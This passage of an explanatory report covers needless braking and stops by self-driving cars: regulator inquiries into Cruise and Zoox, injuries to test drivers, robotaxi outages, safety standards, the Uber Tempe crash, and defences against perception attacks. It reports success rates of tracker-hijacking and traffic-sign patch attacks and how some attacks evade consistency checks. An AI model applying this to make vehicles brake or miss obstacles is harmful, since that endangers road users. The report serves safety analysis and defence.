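The Tesla record is strong evidence that the kind of event it covers rarely leads to a collision. There were no collisions in 25,900 incidents, so the true rate is unlikely to be above about 1 in 7,000, assuming that the incidents were independent and that drivers who crashed were at least as likely to report it as those who didn't. But none of the incidents involved a full stop, so the record isn't evidence about those. Every car also had a person in it who could press the accelerator, which a driverless car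 lacks.

### Cruise and Zoox

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The agency had three reports of Cruise cars braking hard in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind, who then hit the car. It also had reports of Cruise cars getting stuck, and treated the two problems together because both turned the cars into "unexpected roadway obstacles" (NHTSA, 2022).

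By the time NHTSA closed the inquiry in August 2024, it had data on 7,632 hard-braking events in a fleet of 1,194 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), these were all the events above certain thresholds, such as a rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. NHTSA determined that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, meaning someone without a vehicle body around them, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

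Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760, at least nine times the highest rate that the Tesla figures plausibly allow. The comparison is rough because Cruise selected its events by measurement and drove mostly in cities, while the Tesla incidents came largely from drivers' complaints about highway driving. Cruise's total also includes justified braking. If most of the crashes followed needless braking, the rate for needless braking alone would be higher than one in 760.

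Cruise gave three possible causes in its recall filing. The software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, its sensors could become less precise when that person was very near, or it could respond to a risk ahead that it had perceived wrongly. A move-in attack deliberately causes the third kind of error. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Cruise disagreed with NHTSA that a recall was necessary, but recalled the software and updated its perception, prediction and planning.

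NHTSA found a similar pattern at Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. It opened an inquiry in May 2024 after two Toyota Highlanders with Zoox's software braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them. The motorcyclists had minor injuries, according to Claims Journal. When the inquiry closed in March 2025, NHTSA had concluded that Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025).

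Zoox recalled 258 driving systems because they might cause a car to brake hard unexpectedly. According to the recall letter, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), this could happen when a motorcyclist approached rapidly from behind or when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Zoox acknowledged that its software might have been too cautious or wrongly anticipated a collision. It had already updated the whole driverless fleet by November 2024, and NHTSA concluded from Zoox's data that the update had resolved the problem.

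In the Cruise and Zoox cases, the software braked in response to a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind, which is when braking is most dangerous. The motorway shadows that set off Tesla's braking have nothing to do with whether anyone is close behind. An average over all needless braking would hide this difference.

All seven injury crashes in the two inquiries involved vulnerable road users. Simulated tests that added only a following car would leave out the people most clearly shown to be hurt by needless braking. Seven crashes are too few to estimate a reliable injury rate, but they confirm the premise about following traffic, because regulators traced crashes to hard braking that the companies described as unexpected or unnecessary.

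An unnecessary emergency stop can be harmful even though the driver behind is often legally responsible for keeping a safe distance. NHTSA asked whether the robotaxis contributed to the crashes, not whether they were to blame.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, and a striking number of the crashes involved serious mistakes by other drivers. The Waymo cars' own mistakes mostly came from excessive caution. In one apparent case, a Waymo had stopped on a freeway, and a pickup truck lost control, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain.

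### Injuries inside the car

Hard braking can also injure people when nothing hits the car. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. The count comes from injury records that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration.

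BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* cites TechCrunch's finding that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked without explanation. In at least two other incidents the car braked for no clear reason, so the software may have perceived an obstacle that wasn't there.

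Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. Some of the sudden stops were what the company's drivers call "nogo" events, where the driving system shuts down because of an internal problem. Under the definitions used for simulator logs, these would be minimal-risk stops, not perception errors. They still hurt people, so a stop can be too abrupt even when it is the right response to a fault.

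Not all of the 24 injuries are evidence about needless stops. Some followed swerves, and Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that some of Waymo's happened in service depots. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few relative to the millions of miles driven in testing. Waymo likewise pointed to tens of millions of miles with human operators. Both replies are reasonable about how often injuries happen, but neither contradicts the premise that needless braking can cause them.

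Test vehicles may also brake harder than the finished product, since testing is meant to find such faults. But workplace records don't cover paying passengers, who may be less prepared for a sudden stop than a trained driver watching the road. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

### Stopped cars and blocked roads

The clearest evidence about blocked roads comes from events in which many robotaxis stopped at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and in traffic lanes. Waymo reported that the 829 cars it had operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it.

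Those figures appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator. The remaining 4% would be up to 64 cars that someone had to move. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) puts that number at 63 or more. It also gives "over 1500" as the number of stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing cars with stoppages.

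Just a few badly placed cars caused serious trouble. One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others obstructed fire crews at two fires, including the one at the substation, where firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for more vehicles. Stopped Waymos also delayed public transport in seven reported incidents, once by 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said a surge in requests for remote assistance had slowed its responses.

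The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut in its records. Emergency calls were about 40% above average that day, and most had nothing to do with self-driving cars. But SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars, up from six the previous Saturday, and believes the true number is higher because staff put their ordinary duties first.

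More than 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. They belonged to Apollo Go, the commercial service of Baidu, which also develops the Apollo software used in attack research. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

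Other vehicles also seem to have hit the stopped cars. Based on videos circulating online, Key4biz's *Robotaxi Baidu in panne e passeggeri intrappolati nel traffico di Wuhan* describes rear-end collisions that happened even though the robotaxis' hazard lights were flashing. A commentary on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), also mentions several such crashes. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform that triggered a minimal-risk stop in the middle of the road. This is plausible, but the police account gives no technical details.

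The service in Wuhan was still suspended a hundred days later. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China had also stopped authorising robotaxis for several months after the incident and had resumed by late July.

However, none of the immobilisations that NHTSA reviewed in its Cruise inquiry caused a crash or an injury. The agency concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and whether its hazard lights make it easy to see. A stopped car is dangerous on a ring road or in front of a fire station but mostly a nuisance on a quiet side street.

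Robotaxis also get stuck for ordinary reasons. On 4 July 2026, holiday gridlock in San Francisco trapped about a dozen Waymos, and some ran out of battery (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). But robotaxis now obstruct emergency crews often enough that regulators treat this as a general problem. In a letter to robotaxi companies that July, NHTSA's administrator described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (quoted in Stumpf, *'Public Trust Is Earned'*). In Austin, a robotaxi froze in front of an ambulance on its way to a shooting, and a police officer had to drive the robotaxi away (HotHardware, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*).

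None of these events began with a false obstacle, so they support the premise about blocked roads only for lasting stops. A hijacked tracker that disappears after two seconds should let the car continue almost immediately. A stop is more likely to block the road if the planner keeps misjudging a harmless object, as in Wan and colleagues' test with two boxes, or if an overloaded system shuts itself down and waits for remote help. The San Francisco experience suggests that this help may be slow when many cars need it at once.

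### Whether someone could provoke a stop

The premise that someone can trigger a stop at will has the least support from real roads. The regulators' files describe software faults and unlucky circumstances, while the evidence for deliberately triggered stops comes from simulators and filmed tests such as those for *ControlLoc*.

The road cases show that needless braking can have a repeatable trigger. Zoox was able to describe two situations in which its cars might brake needlessly, and its software update removed both triggers. Someone who recreates such a situation could, in principle, cause the braking on purpose, whereas a fault that occurs at random is hard to exploit. Nobody is known to have used the two Zoox triggers deliberately.

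A low crash rate for accidental braking is weak reassurance about deliberately triggered braking. The Tesla incidents happened wherever the software made a mistake, often with nobody close behind, but an attacker could wait until another vehicle was following closely.

A person can stop a car by stepping into the road, whether software or a careful human is driving, so the danger a perception attack adds is rather small for a single stop on a city street. An attack could still be worse because the driver behind sees no reason for the braking, and because a pattern left beside the road might affect every passing car that runs the same software, without anyone standing there. It might not work that reliably on commercial cars.

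### What standards and rules require

The car industry's two main safety standards treat unintended braking as a hazard, but neither limits how often it may happen. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Manufacturers must rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the people involved could avoid harm. These people include the driver behind, so the gap calculation affects the third rating. The three ratings determine how strict development and testing must be, on a scale from A to D.

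A detector can mistake a shadow for an obstacle without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of hazard, which comes from the limits of a system that is working as intended. It requires manufacturers to look for the conditions that trigger such errors and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria they choose and justify themselves.

Perception attacks are hard to classify under this scheme. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers. A printed pattern that makes a car brake exploits a weakness of the kind ISO 21448 addresses, but placing the pattern deliberately is an attack, which is outside that standard's scope. A manufacturer could miss the problem if its safety and security teams each left it to the other.

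UN Regulation No. 152, which the European Union applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to design automatic emergency braking (AEB) to avoid braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision. The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, includes two tests for false braking at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. AEB may not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of braking in either test. The version of the rule that NHTSA issued in 2024 gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

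In the parked-car test, as in a move-in attack, vehicles stand just outside the car's path. Passing the test shows that AEB can ignore these vehicles when it perceives them correctly, but not when their tracked positions have drifted into the lane. Two tests are also too few to reveal rare errors. Regulators have reason not to limit false braking too strictly, since a system that delays braking may hit someone, as in the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

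The AEB rules also leave out much of the braking that causes concern. NHTSA treated Tesla's phantom braking as separate from AEB because cruise control and related features caused it, and a driverless car's planner can trigger a hard stop without AEB. For these cases, US regulators have relied mainly on the general law on safety defects. Once a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a defect, it may not sell affected vehicles until it fixes them.

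That approach usually requires something to go wrong first. NHTSA opened both the Cruise and the Zoox inquiries after reviewing crash reports that companies must file under a standing order. These reports do not cover every collision. One of the four Zoox collisions did not meet the reporting criteria and was discovered only during the inquiry.

China is preparing a rule to address the kind of stoppage that commentators suspect happened in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft mandatory national standard, completed in June 2026, requires a self-driving system to respond sensibly using its onboard software when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

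## Reducing missed obstacles without adding false stops

A car that brakes on weaker evidence will hit fewer obstacles but make more unnecessary stops. Tests of defences against perception attacks therefore need to measure both outcomes, but most published tests measure only one.

### One threshold for both outcomes

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that there is a real obstacle in the lane, and the car must either brake hard or drive on. Call the cost of hitting a real obstacle C_miss and the cost of an unnecessary stop C_false. Braking is a mistake only if the lane is clear, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_false. Driving on is a mistake only if the obstacle is real, so its expected cost is p·C_miss. Braking is the better choice when

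p·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary stop, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

If the software estimates a 5% probability that an obstacle is real on 1,000 occasions, and its estimates are accurate, 50 of the obstacles are real. A car that always brakes makes 950 unnecessary stops, while one that never brakes hits 50 obstacles, which is as bad as 5,000 unnecessary stops. Braking is therefore better, even though 95% of the stops are unnecessary.

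With the same evidence, moving the threshold can only trade missed obstacles for false stops, or the reverse. Reducing both takes better evidence. In Apollo and Autoware, the threshold results from several settings, such as the detector's minimum confidence score and the number of frames needed to open or delete a tracker, so an engineer can't look it up as a single number.

The harm from a mistake also varies from moment to moment. If a motorcyclist is close behind, a needless stop might be ten times as harmful as usual, which raises the threshold to about 9%. Gentle braking is much less harmful than a full stop, so weaker evidence can justify it. The formula assumes the car must decide at once, but a car with three seconds to spare can slow down a little and wait for more frames.

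### When an attacker chooses the evidence

The estimate of p depends on how often similar sensor data has come from real obstacles in ordinary driving. An attacker can produce the same data on a clear road. If a detection appears in the lane, the probability that it is real becomes

p = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f + α)

where π is the share of approaches with a real obstacle, h is the share of real obstacles that the software detects, f is the share of clear roads on which it reports an obstacle by accident, and α is the share of approaches on which an attacker fakes one.

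Suppose π and f are both 1 in 1,000 and h is 95%. Without attackers, p is about 49%. Attackers would have to fake an obstacle on more than 9% of approaches to bring p below the 1% threshold. Real attacks would presumably be far rarer, so the car should keep braking for a convincing fake. An attacker who can produce one will therefore succeed nearly every time. The rule minimises the average harm from missed obstacles and false stops over all drives, but it does little to protect a car under attack.

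A hidden obstacle is a different problem because, with the same numbers, a lane with no detection has about a 0.005% chance of containing a real obstacle, far below the threshold for stopping. If an attack removes every trace of the obstacle, the software has the same evidence as on an empty road, so a threshold low enough to stop the car would stop it nearly everywhere.

A lower threshold helps when an attack leaves some evidence of the obstacle, such as an occasional detection or a few LiDAR points. But it makes false stops easier to cause, since the attacker needs to fake only weak evidence of an obstacle.

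### The Uber crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, which involved no attacker, shows what can happen when developers suppress braking to avoid false alarms. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

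| Time before impact | Speed | State of the driving software |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | LiDAR detects an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | The label alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The label changes to bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object partly in the lane; the car plans to steer around it |
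| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle fully in the path; a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The wait ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time. But each time her label changed, the software discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

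Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 m/s², or braking that changed faster than 5 m/s³. During the wait, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the wait because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the hazard remained after the wait and hard braking could still prevent the collision, the car braked hard. If hard braking could no longer prevent it, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

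Removing the wait alone would probably not have prevented the impact. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began, so stopping in time would have required braking at roughly 8.4 m/s², more than the software's limit. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h, but because of the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h. This estimate ignores how far she would have walked in the meantime, which also affects the timing.

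The Volvo's own AEB might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode. Uber and Volvo thought the two sets of radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

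The NTSB writes that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected. But it concludes that not braking when a crash was unavoidable, and disabling Volvo's AEB without an equivalent replacement, increased the risk.

### Is stopping always the safe default?

The crash seems to support having a self-driving car stop whenever its software is uncertain. It is stronger evidence against delaying hard braking until a hazard is confirmed. Once the software placed an object fully in the car's path, the probability of a real obstacle was surely well above 1%.

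Uber's policy made more sense if the operator could be relied on. If the operator prevents a fraction r of the collisions that the software would otherwise cause, the expected cost of not braking falls to p(1 − r)·C_miss, and the threshold becomes

p > C_false / (C_false + (1 − r)·C_miss)

If a miss is still 100 times as bad as a needless stop, an operator who prevents 99% of these collisions raises the threshold from 1% to 50%. But the operator in Tempe was streaming a television show and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Even if she had prevented every collision whenever she was looking up, r would have been only 66% and the threshold about 3%, compared with 1% for a car with nobody at the wheel.

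Uber also had reason to worry about needless braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its test vehicles were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving autonomously, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed unnecessary braking, but the injuries in the Cruise and Zoox cases show that false alarms can hurt people. A car that stops whenever it is unsure is also easy for an attacker to stop.

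The car in Tempe also had options between a hard stop and no braking. When it left the bend 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and could have stopped with gentle braking of about 2.7 m/s². The software had detected something on the road by then but had not identified it. A better default is therefore to slow down early for an object whose class or path is uncertain, and to brake fully once a collision is likely, even if braking can only make it less severe.

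After the crash, Uber removed the wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an impact, and let braking increase faster, at up to 20 m/s³. It also made the software keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. Uber said that in a simulation of the same crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It also told the NTSB that false hard braking hadn't increased. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), initially on a one-mile loop.

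### Stricter handling of unmatched trackers

Ma and colleagues recommend handling unmatched trackers more strictly to defend against their own attack, *ControlLoc*. They suggest managing trackers hierarchically or giving each one a confidence score, but they didn't test either idea and leave the effect on false alarms and missed objects to future work.

The simplest version would delete unmatched trackers sooner. With Jia and colleagues' main settings, a hijacked tracker lasts 60 frames, or two seconds. If the software deleted it after five frames, the false obstacle would disappear after 0.17 seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² for that long would slow the car by less than 4 km/h, so a brief move-in attack would have little effect.

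But the software would also lose real obstacles. If a detector misses a parked car in 30% of frames, independently each time, it will miss five frames in a row about once every 20 seconds on average. The software would then need six consecutive detections to reopen the tracker, which would take another 0.8 seconds on average. A car at 40 km/h travels nine metres in that time. With the 60-frame rule, the software would almost never lose the parked car this way.

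The Tempe crash shows the danger of discarding a track too readily. A confidence score might limit both missed obstacles and needless emergency stops, because the planner could brake gently for a track with no matching detection and brake harder only if a detection confirmed it. An attacker would then cause a slowdown instead of an emergency stop, and a real obstacle would stay in the list when detection briefly failed.

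### Checks on motion and appearance

Consistency checks look for objects that behave implausibly. PercepGuard predicts an object's class from its movement and compares this with the detector's label, so it can catch an object labeled "person" that moves like a car. PhySense also uses the object's fixed attributes and its interactions with other objects. VOGUES compares object tracking with an estimate of the object's pose.

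Ma and colleagues tested all three. *ControlLoc* passed PercepGuard in 98.8% of cases and PhySense in 89.2%. It passed both because it makes a car appear to drift into or out of a lane, as real cars often do, and because its patch barely changes the car's appearance.

VOGUES failed instead because of false alarms, which it raised in 95% of cases without an attack, averaged over a range of settings. It often matched poses to the wrong objects when several were in view, and its designers had evaluated it only for tracking a single object. PercepGuard's designers had also targeted a different attack, which changes an object's label. The results therefore show that these checks don't protect against tracker hijacking, but they are weaker evidence of how well the checks do their original job. Ma and colleagues also dismiss the defences VisionGuard and PhyScout without testing them, on the grounds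 that a hijacked tracker moves smoothly.

An alarm's effect on the car depends on how the software responds. If the software stops the car, each false alarm causes an unnecessary stop. If it ignores the suspicious object, a false alarm can make the car miss a real obstacle. With a 95% false alarm rate, either policy would make the car unusable. For PercepGuard and PhySense, Ma and colleagues report how often the attack got past each defense but no false alarm rate.

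Filtering the camera image before detection has similar drawbacks. Of five common filters, only median blur weakened *ControlLoc* noticeably, and only when the blur was strong. Blur that strong also made ordinary detection less accurate, so the car would probably miss more real objects.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, a study of cars that share sensor data, proposes a more promising check called PoseGuard. Earlier defences mostly look for disagreements larger than the half-metre shifts in the study's attack. One ignores conflicts covering less than about 2.7 square metres, and the others average over a whole map in which the attack alters fewer than 0.04% of locations. PoseGuard instead compares the shared data around each object that matters for the car's next decision.

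On simulated recordings, PoseGuard detected between 58% and 84% of these attacks, at a setting that gave false alarms in 5% of normal cases. On recordings of real traffic, it detected only 49% to 53%. In the closed-loop tests, it flagged the attack in all 22 runs, including those in which the car didn't react.

PoseGuard works mainly because the attacker has to amplify the false data to outweigh the data from honest cars. It detected only 9% to 15% of unamplified attacks on simulated recordings, but those attacks also moved the target less accurately. An attacker can therefore lower the chance of detection by accepting a weaker attack. The study doesn't cover what the car should do after an alarm, and it reports no rate of unnecessary stops for a car using PoseGuard.

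### Fusion led by LiDAR

Combining the camera with LiDAR can reduce both collisions and unnecessary stops, because an attack on the camera leaves the LiDAR data intact. Ma and colleagues found almost no benefit when Apollo's fusion relied mainly on the camera. *ControlLoc* still caused a collision or unnecessary stop in 76.8% of runs, compared with 77.5% without fusion. When the fusion relied mainly on LiDAR, it could often correct the error, but they give no success rate for that setup.

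LiDAR-led fusion mainly protects against attacks on cameras. An attacker who can spoof LiDAR would gain more control over the car, and a physical object that deceives both sensors, like Cao and colleagues' altered traffic cone, would still cause a collision. Adding a sensor also doesn't solve problems in later stages of the driving system. The Uber vehicle had LiDAR, radar and cameras, and it hit the woman even though its LiDAR had tracked her for more than five seconds.

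### Independent emergency braking

A separate automatic emergency braking (AEB) system can brake when the main software has missed an obstacle, but it can't cancel a stop that the planner has commanded. AEB therefore helps prevent collisions but not unnecessary stops, and it may cause a few more of them.

Suppose the main software and the AEB each miss 1% of real obstacles and each brake on 1% of clear roads, and their errors are independent. If either system can apply the brakes, the car fails to brake for only 0.01% of obstacles, but it brakes on about 2% of clear roads. If both must agree before the car brakes, it fails to brake for about 2% of obstacles and brakes on only 0.01% of clear roads.

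Real AEB limits the extra false braking by acting late. In Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, it activated 1.4 seconds before impact, so a ghost car 50 metres ahead wouldn't trigger it at city speeds. Braking this late often reduces the force of a crash instead of preventing it, especially at higher speeds.

An AEB system's independence from the main software matters as much as its timing. If it gets its obstacle data from the same hijacked tracker, it will repeat the main software's error. Volvo's AEB system used its own radar and camera, so it might have detected what Uber's software misinterpreted. Uber later changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, which allowed both systems to run together.

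### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the driving software while the car drives and warns of an approaching failure. *EvoEye*, by Cheng and colleagues, reads the messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules. A small neural network uses the last five frames to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. Each estimate takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which is fast enough for use while driving.

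Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on Apollo in CARLA, without an attacker, in 75 highway runs and 132 runs at a junction. They set the target false-alarm rate at either 5% or 1% of safe frames, and counted alarms that lasted for one frame or three in a row. The table converts their precision and recall figures into numbers of runs.

| False alarm setting and duration | Highway crashes detected | Alarms in crash-free highway runs | Junction crashes detected | Alarms in crash-free junction runs |
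|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, one frame | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| 5%, three frames | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 | 91 of 99 | 18 of 33 |
| 1%, one frame | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |
| 1%, three frames | 16 of 25 | 19 of 50 | 55 of 99 | 2 of 33 |

A false alarm rate of 5% applies to each frame. An average highway run lasted about 430 frames, so a monitor at exactly that rate would raise about 20 false alarms per run, and even one counts against a crash-free run. At this setting, the monitor detected all 25 highway crashes but also raised false alarms in 84% of crash-free runs.

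At the most sensitive setting, the median warning came 4.2 seconds before a highway crash and 2.8 seconds before a junction crash, which is usually enough time to stop. However, the monitor was meant to recognise the last three seconds before a collision. At least half of the highway warnings came earlier than that, so some may have been false alarms that happened to precede a crash. Cheng and colleagues make the same criticism of the methods they compared with the monitor. One of these, based on time to collision, detected all 99 junction crashes by sounding an alarm in all 132 runs.

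Training the monitor on new scenes similar to those it had got wrong improved the results somewhat. On the highway, it recognised 56.4% of dangerous frames, up from 48.9%, and a larger share of its alarms was correct. At the junction, it recognised 75.0%, up from 64.8%, but slightly more of its alarms were false.

*EvoEye* raises alarms but doesn't brake, so the study doesn't measure a rate of unnecessary stops. If every alarm triggered an emergency stop, most of the crash-free highway runs would include at least one. Because these scenes were difficult, alarms would probably be rarer in ordinary traffic, but crashes would be much rarer still. Such a monitor seems better suited to triggering a gentle slowdown than an emergency stop.

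The monitor also might not detect an attack, because it reads Apollo's internal messages, and a hijacked tracker produces messages that resemble those for a vehicle changing lanes. During a move-out attack, the road might therefore appear to be getting safer.

### Which closed-loop tests report false stops

Most recent defence studies that include closed-loop driving don't report how often the defended car stops unnecessarily. *AdROD* (2026) tests a detector designed to resist patches on stop signs. It counts missed and marginal stops, but every simulated run contains a sign at which the car should stop, so the test can't produce a stop for a sign that isn't there.

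The results do show how waiting for confirmation delays a response. One version of the defence runs continuously, but the other activates only after the tracked sign has been missing for a set number of frames. At high speeds, this delay leaves less distance for braking. At the simulation's 20 frames per second, a ten-frame wait would last half a second, during which a car at 35 mph (56 km/h) would travel almost eight metres. Uber's wait had the same drawback, though it lasted twice as long and began much closer to the collision.

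*AD²* proposes an attack detector for end-to-end driving models and uses a driving score to measure the effect of attacks. The score is the share of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. A car that brakes hard for no reason and then drives on can still complete the whole route, so an unnecessary stop may not lower the score.

Ganiuly and colleagues' tests of simple safety controllers are an exception. Their safeguards reduced both collisions and false emergency braking by more than half, so it seems possible to improve both at once. But the tests don't show whether the same safeguards would work in a full-stack system against an attacker who knows about them.

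## Whether the results hold for commercial cars and end-to-end driving models

Nearly all the rates so far come from Apollo, Autoware or research software with public code. Most cars on the road run private software, and some newer driving systems replace the separate modules with one neural network. The few published tests of commercial cars mostly record what the car displays rather than how it brakes. Tests of end-to-end models more often include driving, but usually only in a simulator.

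### Traffic-sign attacks on cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was an early report that altered speed-limit signs could consistently fool a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 to see whether such attacks work on cars in general. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four, but all are among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One of the four recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed-limit signs, and one recognises both.

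The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they used two public detectors as stand-ins to create patterns with RP2, SIB and FTE, the attacks from the earlier stop-sign study by largely the same group. They then drove each car towards the printed signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a parking structure. Three attacks, two stand-in detectors and five pairings of car and sign made 30 set-ups, and the researchers ran each one three times. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

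The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 set-ups and worked every time in the other two, which both targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers report an average of 51.6% against research models the attacker hadn't used. FTE had the best record in its own paper, where it also fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it fooled none of these four cars.

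Three runs are too few to establish much about any one set-up, since zero successes in three is compatible with a true success rate of up to 71%. But the attacks failed in all 84 runs across four cars, which makes it fairly clear that patterns developed on public detectors seldom work on cars like these. The two exceptions show that keeping a model private doesn't guarantee protection.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems high, because the estimate includes every car sold by the five brands, although they tested one model from each of four of them.

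The test also checked only what the dashboard displayed. Hiding a stop sign from the perception system removes its icon from the display, but an attentive driver can still see the sign.

### Why the cars were harder to fool

Part of the explanation may be how the cars store signs. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign's type and location stored after 60 seconds, and cleared them only when they passed the spot. A tracker with Jia and colleagues' main settings would have deleted the sign after two seconds.

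This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Divide the approach to a sign into m periods, each just long enough for the car to detect and store it, and let f₁ to f_m be the attack's success rates in those periods. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed in all of them:

P(hidden) = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

A false sign needs only one success:

P(false sign stored) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m)

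With five periods and a 50% success rate in each, the attacker succeeds in hiding a real sign 3% of the time and in planting a false one 97% of the time. Trackers have a similar bias.

Wang and colleagues applied the formula to outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, this time giving the attacker full knowledge of the detector.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original paper | Set-ups that fooled a car on sale | Frames with the sign hidden, known model | Estimate with sign memory, known model |
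|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

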